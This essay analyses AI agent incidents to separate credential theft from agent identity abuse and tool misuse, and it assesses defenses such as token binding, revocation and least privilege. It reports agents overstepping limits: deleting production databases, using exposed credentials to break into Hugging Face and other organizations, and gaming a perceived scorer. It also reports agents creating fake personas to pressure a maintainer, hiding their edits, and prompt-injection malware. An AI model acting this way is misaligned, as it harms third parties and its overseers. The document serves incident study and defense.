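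The second premise is true but has little practical use while nobody can remove the cause. Every model in the competition followed planted instructions at least sometimes, and David C's argument gives a reason to expect that some risk will remain.

The third premise sets a fair standard, and the new categories meet it even for attacks that begin with injection. If the GitHub user had given the agent a token that covered only the public repository, the model might still have obeyed the instructions in the attacker's issue, but the agent could not have read the salary. Someone who looked only for injected text would have tried to improve the filter instead of limiting the agent's authority.

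The objection is partly right. In both documented chains, a model that ignored the planted text would have leaked nothing, so injection was a necessary cause. Companies whose agents read material from strangers therefore have good reason to choose models that resist it. The skeptic is also right that a catalog counts one event twice if it records EchoLeak once as prompt injection and again as a harmful use of authority. To avoid overstating the number of incidents, the catalog needs to list the cause and the effect as separate fields of a single record.

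## How agent identity abuse differs from credential theft

In credential theft, an outsider acquires a credential to use it elsewhere as its holder would. For example, they could steal the accounts assistant's key from its software settings and query the finance database themselves, without influencing the model. In agent identity abuse, the credential may stay where the company put it, and the agent that rightfully holds it may carry out the act.

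Credential theft and agent identity abuse can both expose a salary to the wrong person through a query that the database accepted. A company needs to know which one occurred, because a measure that stops credential theft may not stop identity abuse.

### Two routes to a salary

Suppose an outsider finds an old backup of the assistant's settings, copies the service account's key from it, and queries payroll data from a rented computer. The table compares this theft with Dana's request.

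| Step | The outsider with the copied key | Dana, through the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Copies the key from the backup | Opens the chat window with her own login |
| Sending the query | Runs their own program | Asks a question, and the assistant's software sends the query |
| The database's check | The key is genuine and covers payroll | The key is genuine and covers payroll |
| The database's log | The service account, from an unfamiliar address | The service account, from its usual address |
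| The assistant's own record | Nothing | Dana's question, the query and the answer |
| Afterwards | Still has the key | Has one salary and no key |

The outsider can now copy every table the service account can read, without going through the model or its instructions. Dana gets only what the assistant will do for her, and she loses that access when the company closes her account.

The database's check gives the same result in both columns because the key is a bearer token, so the easiest clue is the network address. The assistant runs on the company's servers, so its queries normally come from the same few addresses and the same software. Anyone who checks can spot a query sent with the right key from a rented computer. Dana's query looks normal because the right software sent it from the right machine, and only the assistant's own record shows that she asked for it.

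A familiar address doesn't rule out theft, though. An outsider who has broken into the assistant's server can use the stolen key from there, and the database log will look normal.

### Multi-factor login, token binding and revocation

Multi-factor login asks a person for something besides a password, such as the code from Dana's phone. This makes a stolen password much less useful, but it doesn't protect a token the service issues after login. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2025) describes attackers who get around multi-factor login by stealing session cookies, which show a website that a browser has already logged in. The assistant's service account has no phone to receive a code. The code also doesn't stop Dana from asking about a salary, because she is who she claims to be. Multi-factor login helps against identity abuse when someone lies about who they are, as in the ServiceNow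 case.

Token binding ties a token to a private key held by the client program. The program proves that it has the key with each request, so a token copied without the key is useless. If the backup had contained a bound token, the database would have rejected the outsider's query, unless the private key was in the same backup. Binding would not block Dana's request, because the assistant's software can supply the proof.

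In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) treat token theft and the confused deputy as separate threats, and count binding a token to a program as a defense only against theft. They work for VotalAI, which sells security software for agents. When they attacked their own system for issuing bound tokens, a stolen token still worked if the attacker could present the bound program's identity, so binding depends on protecting that identity. They credit MCP with partial protection against theft because each of its tokens is valid for only one tool server. If a thief steals the assistant's token for a document store, it won't work at the payment service but may still work at the document store.

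Revocation means canceling a credential before it expires. Once every service has stopped accepting the stolen key, the outsider's copy is useless. The assistant also stops working until the company gives it a new key, which should not go into the same backup. Revoking the key would interrupt Dana only until the new one arrived. If the new key had the same permissions, she could ask the same question and get the same answer, so the company has to change what the assistant may do for her.

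Dantuluri and Sundi list revocation as a defense against confused deputies and compromised sub-agents, but not against token theft. For token theft, they recommend binding, short lifetimes and regular key replacement. Omitting revocation there is hard to justify, since companies used it to end one of the best-documented thefts involving an agent.

### Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens and an idle agent

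Drift is a chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. Companies connect Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift holds OAuth tokens for those connections. According to the client alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. Adversa AI traces the intruders' path from Salesloft's code repositories to the cloud storage that held the tokens.

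*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the case, describes how the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. They then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other services. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active Drift tokens for Salesforce. Google later found that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it revoked those tokens.

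Some accounts describe this as an attack on or through an agent. The headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* links the thefts to a "third-party AI agent". Adversa AI's guide to agent identity abuse uses Drift as its main example of stolen tokens because "the tokens were the identity". That fairly describes how Salesforce recognized Drift, and it also fits OWASP's category of identity spoofing (T9).

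Agent identity abuse is action by or through an agent. The Drift case was credential theft, because the thieves sent their own queries to Salesforce without using an agent. The theft could have gone ahead with Drift's chat agent switched off for the whole ten days, and a calendar program with the same tokens would have exposed the same records. Larsen and colleagues call Drift a third-party application, and their account of the theft does not depend on Drift having a language model.

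A company that treats the Drift breach as agent abuse may fix the wrong things. Better instructions for the chat agent, a filter for injected text or a human check on its tool calls would not have stopped any of the thieves' queries. Google advised Drift's customers to revoke and replace credentials, search the exposed data for secrets, and check whether the thieves had used any of those secrets.

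Adversa AI is more persuasive about permissions. It says most integrations request full access because that is easier, and that this is why Drift's access was enough to export entire Salesforce databases. Excessive permissions make theft more damaging for the same reason they make the accounts assistant dangerous in Dana's hands. Reducing permissions helps in both cases, though the cases are different.

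It claims that the thieves' activity was nearly indistinguishable from normal use, so only detecting unusual behavior could catch it. This needs qualifying, because although the queries may have looked normal, their origin often did not. Google published 20 network addresses linked to the campaign, and 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. A chat service has little reason to connect through Tor. Google also listed names that the thieves' software gave when it connected, including one for a tool that fetched data from several organizations. A customer that accepted Drift's tokens only from Salesloft's own addresses could have refused the requests from Tor without analyzing any behavior. One of the other two addresses belonged to Amazon's cloud, where Drift also ran, so it might have attracted less attention.

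### METR: from a prompt to a stolen key

An agent did help the thief in a case at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server and had deliberately put the agents' dashboard on the internet behind a Google login. An error in the dashboard's AI-written code silently disabled the login, leaving the dashboard open to anyone for several days.

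An attacker prompted an agent to reveal the API key it used to call a developer's models. The attacker also added an SSH key, a credential for logging in to the server remotely, to keep access. Over three weeks, the attacker used the API key to consume about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the developer had given METR for free. METR's investigation found no compromise beyond the API key, which gave access only to public models.

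The case contains several different failures:

| Event | Whose authority was involved | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The login stops working | The dashboard lets in any visitor | Access-control failure |
| The attacker prompts the agent | The attacker acts through an agent set up for the researcher | Agent identity abuse |
| The agent retrieves the key | The agent uses its access to the server | Tool misuse, if it used a tool |
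| The key appears in the agent's answer | The attacker now has a copy of METR's credential | Credential theft |
| The attacker adds an SSH key | The attacker gains a separate way into the server | A planted credential |
| The attacker calls the models for three weeks | The attacker uses METR's authority directly | Use of a stolen credential |

The case became credential theft when the answer reached the attacker. Until then, the attacker could use METR's account only through the agent. Afterwards, the attacker could call the models directly, even if the researcher had shut the agent down.

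METR would have needed to cancel the key as soon as a stranger had seen it, even if nobody used the copy, which is a reason to date the theft before the first call with the copied key. METR suspects that the attacker was looking through newly registered websites for exposed keys, and so intended to steal one from the start. That intention explains the prompt, but it is not enough to date the theft earlier, because the same prompt would have failed if the agent had been unable to read the key.

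METR does not say how the agent found the key. It may have opened a file or run a command, which would be tool misuse. If the key was already in the model's input, the agent needed no tool to find it, and the case went from identity abuse to theft without tool misuse in between.

The accounts assistant is less exposed to this attack because its software attaches the credential outside the model, so the model can't reveal it when asked. But if the company added a tool for running commands so that the assistant could sort invoice files, and that tool could read the software's settings, it could also reveal the credential that protects payroll.

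Revocation works only after someone notices the theft, and METR gives three reasons why it was slow to notice. Its staff were used to heavy model use and strange error messages. Its internal dashboard did not show all staff when the provider was refusing requests because of too much traffic. The credits were also free, so no bill or spending limit drew attention to their use. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

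Spread over three weeks, $600,000 is about $29,000 a day, but thieves of AI access have spent much faster. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day and, in the worst cases, reached $1 million before anyone stopped them. In another case, a network of hijacked computers used leaked credentials to make millions of model calls in about 24 hours, until someone revoked the credentials. Resellers offer such access on underground markets.

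### Coding assistants on the victim's machine

An intruder can also use an agent that already runs on the victim's computer. Coding assistants are useful for this because they can often run commands and read a developer's files, which may include keys. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen* ("Google warns of autonomous AI attacks") describes malware called DUSTMAKER that uses prompt injection to make coding assistants run commands in the background. The malware hides in folders where coding tools keep their settings. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that a group called TeamPCP has used malicious prompts to run commands unnoticed, and has altered the descriptions of open-source packages so that AI assistants would recommend malicious software to developers.

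While the assistant is running the commands, most signs of theft are missing because the requests come from the developer's own machine and account. Token binding doesn't help, because the private key is on the same machine and the assistant's software can use it. The developer could have authorized the commands, so under the test used for Dana's requests, this is tool misuse rather than identity abuse. If a command sends a key to the intruder, the tool misuse leads to credential theft. Location and device checks become useful again when the intruder uses that key from another computer.

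An attack can also use an agent's software without the model making any decision. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported on MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, a suspected North Korean group that posed as recruiters to break into cryptocurrency organizations in North America and Europe. Once inside, the group changed settings files in the organizations' code repositories. When a developer then started Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the changed settings triggered the download of a backdoor, a program that gives intruders continuing access. The download did not depend on the model following a prompt. The same trick could work with any program that runs commands from a settings file, and calling it tool misuse by the agent would be misleading.

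The group also created GitHub access tokens and named them after Microsoft Copilot, which was not involved, so that they would look ordinary to an administrator reading a list of tokens. If an agent's identity includes its name, as OWASP's definition suggests, the intruders were impersonating an agent. But the name gave the tokens no permissions. To detect such tokens, an administrator would need to check who created each one and what it can do.

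### Agents that work for the thief

In other cases, the thieves run the agents themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, describes one from the second quarter of that year. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organization's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there. In less than six hours, the attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of third-party credentials. The agents managed the search for vulnerable systems, fixed technical problems and changed network addresses without human help.

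Google also found a separate server with a system called Recon, which sorted and tested more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. Many keys in a large stolen collection will no longer work, and automated testing helps a thief find the valid ones quickly enough to use them before their owners revoke them. The Drift thieves had at least ten days before the mass revocation, while the agents in the other campaign collected thousands of credentials in hours.

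Because those agents ran in the first victim's cloud, their traffic came from legitimate addresses. A target that blocked Tor or addresses with a bad reputation might still have let it through. An allowlist of the addresses from which a token is normally used would have been a better defense, but it fails if the thief works from the token holder's own server.

Anthropic reported another campaign in November 2025 and named the group behind it GTG-1002. According to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*, this Chinese-backed group used Anthropic's model Claude to try to break into about 30 companies around the world and steal information, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that agents did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each attempt. This estimate doesn't show that the same people would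 have failed without the agents.

Attackers using agents also targeted METR in May 2026. They searched its public systems for weaknesses, tried to log in with stolen passwords, tried to obtain OAuth tokens and sent deceptive messages to staff. METR found no sign that they had reached any non-public data.

Human involvement has since fallen further in at least one operation. In September, Google said it had not seen criminals use fully autonomous attack systems against real targets. By November, it had found a server running agents that compared web applications before and after a security update, identified the flaw the update fixed, wrote an attack and launched it without human involvement. The agents exploited software flaws, so they did not need a stolen credential to begin.

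When a thief's agent logs in with a stolen key, the case is better classified as credential theft, with the agent recorded as the thief's tool. The definition of agent identity abuse seems to fit, because an agent is acting under an identity that should not apply, but by that reasoning any credential theft would count as agent identity abuse if the thief used an agent instead of a script. Either way, an outsider has the key and the victim has to revoke it. The agent is also doing what its principal, the thief, wants. The definition fits much better when an agent working for a legitimate user finds someone else's credential and uses it without any outsider telling it to.

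## Misuse without an attacker

Suppose Dana asks the accounts assistant to reconcile March's payments, and the finance database rejects the query because the service account's password has expired. A clerk would call the IT department, but the assistant's software returns the rejection to the model as an error, and the model looks for another way to finish the job. If it can read files and finds the payroll manager's key in an old script, it may try that key, and the database will accept it. Nobody has planted malicious instructions or stolen anything, and Dana asked only for a reconciliation.

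An agent may have little information about where its authority ends. It can find out which files open and which keys work, but a key can work even if its owner never agreed to the agent's use of it. When a service refuses a request, the agent may not know whether the cause is a fault the company would like it to fix or a rule the company wants it to follow. The agent can also confuse a test database with the live one, since companies often keep both side by side with the same tables and similar names. A command that is harmless on the test copy can seriously damage the live database.

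### Two deleted databases

The Replit agent that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 had access that allowed deletion, so only the user's instructions to make no changes protected the data.

The agent in the PocketOS case used access that nobody had given it for the task. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental companies, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 April 2026. The agent had a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test code before customers use it. When a credential did not match, the agent searched unrelated files and found a token for Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it permitted far more. The agent used one command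 to delete the production database and the backups stored with it.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of failures, records that the loss disrupted PocketOS and its customers before Railway helped recover the data and patched its safeguards. The detail about the unrelated file comes from Crane's account, while the database entry, which is based on press reports, mentions only a "broadly scoped" token.

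When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote a confession that listed the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because it was written afterwards, but it is better evidence that the agent had access to the rules and that they did not prevent the deletion.

If the token had been limited to web domains, the agent's mistake would only have produced another error message. In the Replit case, a narrower credential would have helped only if someone had decided in advance to prevent the agent from deleting live data, which developers sometimes need to do.

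### Amazon and the Kiro outage

Amazon denies that an AI agent caused a failure in its cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, was interrupted for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The newspaper's sources said Kiro had chosen to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

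The instruction seems to have been broad. A senior AWS employee quoted by The Decoder said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Employees also said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they did not.

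In its public reply, Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It describes the event as extremely limited, saying it affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

Amazon's reply does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the employees agree that the agent had too much access. The two accounts differ on what to call the cause. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but the role only made the deletion possible. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro chose deletion as a way to fix the problem, and an engineer might have chosen a less drastic fix.

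The sources also disagree about a second incident, which employees linked to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding tools. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The *Tech giant* article reports Amazon as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which does not rule out a problem inside the company.

### Passwords in ten sessions

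An agent can expose a credential without using it. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports that a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a settings file containing an access token for GitLab, a service for storing code. The file also held production passwords, a token for the human-resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

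The assistant needed one token but read the whole file. It did this in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the software sent the contents to the outside company that ran the model. Once, when a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and advised replacing the credentials. The report mentions no misuse of the passwords. The account comes from NordLayer and also serves as an advertisement for its monitoring product, which found the leak.

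This case helps explain why an agent might treat a credential in a file as permission to use it. The assistant had project instructions to fetch a credential from a file, and NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika says engineers often give such instructions. PocketOS's agent also took a token from a file, but without permission. The two actions look much alike from inside the agent's loop. They differ in what the credential's owner had agreed to, which the file may not record.

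In NordLayer's other example, an employee wanted an assistant to retrieve pages from Confluence, the company's documentation system, but the company's MCP connection appeared to block access. The employee asked whether a new API token would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did. TechRadar says the agent "bypassed" the restriction, but it also reports that the employee suggested the token. Much of the responsibility therefore lies with the employee, who may not have known whether the block was a policy or a fault.

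### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials on a much larger scale. OpenAI was testing, with some safeguards switched off, how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in an assigned program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets.

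In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed the four accounts on other services. Its August technical report describes whose authority the agents used.

| Whose authority | How the agents got it | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | OpenAI gave them a shared credential for installing software packages | Left messages for one another in May |
| Hugging Face users' | They found credentials exposed on the internet | Uploaded datasets and gained further access |
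| Hugging Face's own | They extracted credentials from its production systems | Read private data and expanded their access |
| Account holders' on four other services | They found more exposed credentials | Relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read the other two |

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They gained administrator-level access to one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the later report, the agents also used another customer's application as a relay, which required no login. If this was the relay account in the July disclosure, the agents did not need an exposed credential to use it.

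Agents had used exposed credentials in earlier training runs. On 13 May, one needed a missing protein database file and searched for it with a Hugging Face user's exposed token. On 26 May, others found six such tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the events of 26 May with the July attack, but they show that agents treated working credentials as usable even in tasks far less aggressive than breaking into software.

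Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices to examine the July attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through the package service and that about 700 of them joined the attack. On 10 July, one agent posted Hugging Face users' credentials for the others. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked.

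Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into the assigned programs, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained that way. According to Wijk and colleagues, many of the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how to deceive this scorer. OpenAI did not use such a scorer, so the agents could have scored perfectly by submitting the flags they had calculated.

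OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions. The two accounts overlap, since an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check those classifications closely.

Later evidence does not fit Fortune's (2026) July headline that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues searched for such statements in only 10 to 30 records, but they found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune that the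 agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he may well be right about its aim.

Some agents held back. One refused to take part. Another found a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it for that, but kept using the credentials it already had. When an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner from a compromised account, a second agent vetoed the message as social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first complied. None tried to alert a human, though one considered reporting exposed credentials before concluding that this was not its task.

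### Three organizations and a false simulation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations.

The task was again to find a flag on another machine. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

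The three models involved caused different kinds of damage:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared the fictional target's name. In four runs, it extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 opened an account on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and published a malicious package. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to reach more of its infrastructure.
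- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, with methods that included reading credentials from an exposed page.

Anthropic argues that Claude mostly acted on a false belief. Test environments often contain realistic companies, and the prompt had ruled out the internet, so it was "arguably" reasonable for Claude to treat real systems as simulated. This is a good defense of the first steps, because an agent that has been misinformed about which systems belong to a test is not knowingly breaking into real ones.

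The defense is weaker for what happened later. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually recognized that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Anthropic says that models that recognized a real system and continued did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its account of the incident describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. Mythos 5 considered that the registry might be real and that publishing the package would then be wrong, but convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the calendar showed 2026. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into the difference because these were separate tests, not a controlled comparison.

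### Invented people on GitHub

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so they could download tools and be tested under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs on simulated networks with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

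In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. The project's rules required a human maintainer to approve the change. The agent researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer for approval. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

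The agent opened accounts under the names of invented people to try to convince the maintainer that several independent people supported the code. This is identity abuse through false personas, even though the agent used nobody else's accounts or credentials and the login system worked correctly. One agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

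AISI's instructions had not ruled out social engineering or attacks over the open internet. A mistake in the prompt also led some agents to believe they could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as AISI intended, so the mistake does not fully explain their behavior.

AISI cannot say how far the agent understood that its targets were real people, an uncertainty Willison also quotes from AISI's technical paper. Better information about the test might correct an agent that mistakes a real maintainer for a character in an exercise, but it would not help if the agent knows the maintainer is real and lies anyway. Anthropic and AISI both planned independent reviews with METR, which could help distinguish these possibilities.

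### Security incident, misaligned model or bad permissions?

People who have studied these cases explain them in three ways, and each explanation puts most of the responsibility on a different party.

Security specialists tend to treat misuse without an attacker as a security incident. On this view, an agent that breaks into a company is an intruder, whatever its reasons, and whoever runs it must contain it and respond to warnings. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes this view, and Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supports it with OpenAI's findings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents, and the on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken over the package service with administrator powers.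 OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

AISI also treats its case as "a serious security incident", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had been active since 25 July, three days before the alert. On this reading, AISI and OpenAI are responsible as operators, and would still be responsible if another company had built the models.

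A second group sees evidence of misaligned models, meaning models that don't behave as their developers and users want. OpenAI describes its models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One outside investigator, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot".

The best evidence for this reading comes from OpenAI's training records. During training, software rewards a model for successful results, which makes similar behavior more likely. One agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the interface didn't allow it. The agent gave itself administrator powers, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. Developers who reward models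 for getting around obstacles share responsibility when those models later get around a rule, including in a customer's systems.

OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that required impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when they ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's coding product. This is encouraging for customers, but OpenAI sells that product. The result also means that the models' restraint depended heavily on instructions and software that another operator might leave out.

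The remaining explanation is that people gave the agents the wrong permissions. Amazon holds this view about Kiro. Anthropic comes close to it, describing its own incidents as nearer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. The harness is the software around the model. Crane blamed systemic failures at two vendors for the loss at PocketOS. In this view, the people responsible are those who granted the access or designed a system that made excessive access easy. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler tells organizations deploying agents that the risk is no longer hypothetical, but advises them not to infer an industry pattern from the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures.

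AISI gave several models the same kind of task and internet access, so its results are a rough test of whether permissions alone explain the behavior.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The model seems to matter as well as open internet access, because the rates differed more than they should have if access alone explained them. The evidence is limited, though, because the nine affected runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one connected line of activity, and later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind.

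The explanations are compatible because they address different parts of each incident. At PocketOS, the token's excessive permissions explain how much the agent could destroy, but not why it went looking for a token. At OpenAI, training may explain why agents kept searching for a way around their tasks, and the missed alerts explain why they had time to find one.

The choice between them matters in practice when the parties are separate. Amazon built Kiro, ran it and employed the engineers, so it was responsible for the outage in any case, and the dispute mainly affects its product's reputation. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic made the model, Cursor supplied the agent, Railway accepted the token, and PocketOS kept the token where the agent could read it. Each company could blame another. Companies with an interest in the answer also hold much of the evidence. According to The Decoder's *After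 Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to lead or review root-cause investigations, with access to the models and their training data.

### What "misuse" means when nobody intended harm

In ordinary speech, a person can misuse something without meaning to do wrong. A patient who misreads a label and takes twice the dose has misused the medicine, though she only wanted to get well. A use is misuse when it departs from what the user had permission or reason to do. Calling an agent's act misuse in this sense doesn't imply that the agent has motives or deserves blame.

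In Dana's payroll request, the test was whether the principal could have authorized the act. OpenAI could not have authorized anyone to use Hugging Face customers' accounts, so using them was identity abuse. The PocketOS deletion is harder to classify, because Crane could have ordered the agent to delete his own company's database. But the test depends on the agent using authority that someone gave it. When an agent finds a credential for itself, an investigator first has to ask whether anyone entitled to grant that authority had granted it for this task.

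| Case | Authority used | Had someone entitled to grant it done so? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Access to the live database | Yes, though the user had forbidden changes | Tool misuse |
| PocketOS | A token for managing web domains | Not for this task | Identity abuse that led to tool misuse |
| Kiro | An operator's role | Yes, more broadly than Amazon intended | Tool misuse, if the reported deletion is accurate |
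| Ten sessions | Access to a settings file | Yes, to fetch one token | Tool misuse |
| OpenAI | Credentials of Hugging Face and other services' users | No | Identity abuse |
| Anthropic | Credentials taken from outside organizations | No | Identity abuse, at first under a mistaken belief |
| AISI | Accounts under invented names | No real person stood behind the names | Identity abuse through a false persona |

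Exposing a credential does not authorize an agent to use it, just as leaving a key under a doormat does not invite whoever finds it into the house. The owner's carelessness may still affect how a court or an insurer divides the loss.

Whether an agent recognized a limit matters to an investigator even if the agent cannot be blamed. The competent-clerk standard is useful when an instruction such as "Sort out the overdue invoices" leaves the limits unstated. It is less necessary when the agent has written in its reasoning that the user authorized one server and not another. Such a record shows that the model recognized the limit and crossed it anyway, so a clearer instruction might not have helped. In the Anthropic runs where Claude still took the targets to be simulated, accurate information about the environment might have helped.

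## Which defenses work against which threat

Because an agent may recognize a limit and cross it anyway, most defenses against tool misuse and identity abuse act on the agent's tools and credentials instead of on the model. Four events at the company show how far each defense reaches:

- A fraudster's message in the supplier mailbox tells the assistant to email suppliers' bank details to an outside address.
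- Dana asks the assistant for a colleague's salary.
- An outsider copies one of the assistant's tokens and replays it, which means sending it to the finance database from another computer.
- Dana asks the assistant to delete duplicate supplier records, and it deletes Northgate Packaging as a duplicate of Northgate Paper.

For the last event, suppose that the assistant has a tool for deleting supplier records and that Dana may delete them.

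### Fewer and narrower tools

The company can start by removing tools the assistant doesn't need and narrowing the rest. Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege at five levels: the tools an agent can see, the tools it may use at the current step, the values it may pass to them, the data they return, and the permissions it hands to other agents. The assistant's database tool accepts any query. If the company replaced it with one that takes an invoice number and returns only the amount and payment status, the assistant would have no bank details to email and no way to look up a salary.

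This limit exists only in the tool. An outsider with a copied token can query the database directly, so narrowing the tool doesn't help against replay unless the company also narrows the credential. For deletions, the company could provide a tool that archives records and lets staff restore them. The assistant might still confuse the two Northgates, but Dana could undo the mistake.

Microsoft describes a related limit in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. Changes to an agent's tools take effect only when someone republishes the agent, so if planted text persuades it to add an action that forwards logs to an outside address, the addition has no effect until then. An agent that already has an email tool could still use it to forward the logs. Microsoft's example is not a test. Surapani and colleagues report that researchers have tested AgenTRIM, a system that filters an agent's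 tools at each step, on the AgentDojo benchmark.

### Authorization outside the model

Even with a narrow tool, the model chooses the values in each call. A separate program can check those values before the call runs, using rules the model can't change. ScopeGate, which Mellafe Zuvic built and tested, works this way.

Surapani and colleagues trace how such a check would work when a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings and one invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. At the start, the software records that the task covers only reading that week's calendar. When the invitation arrives, the software labels its text as untrusted. The model then tries to read the salary from the human-resources system, which the software blocks because the task doesn't cover it. The software also blocks the model's attempt to send the email. The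 user can review the refusal and, if it was wrong, approve the action once.

Neither refusal requires the software to recognize the invitation as an attack. But this is a worked example, not an experiment, and the result depends on where the check runs:

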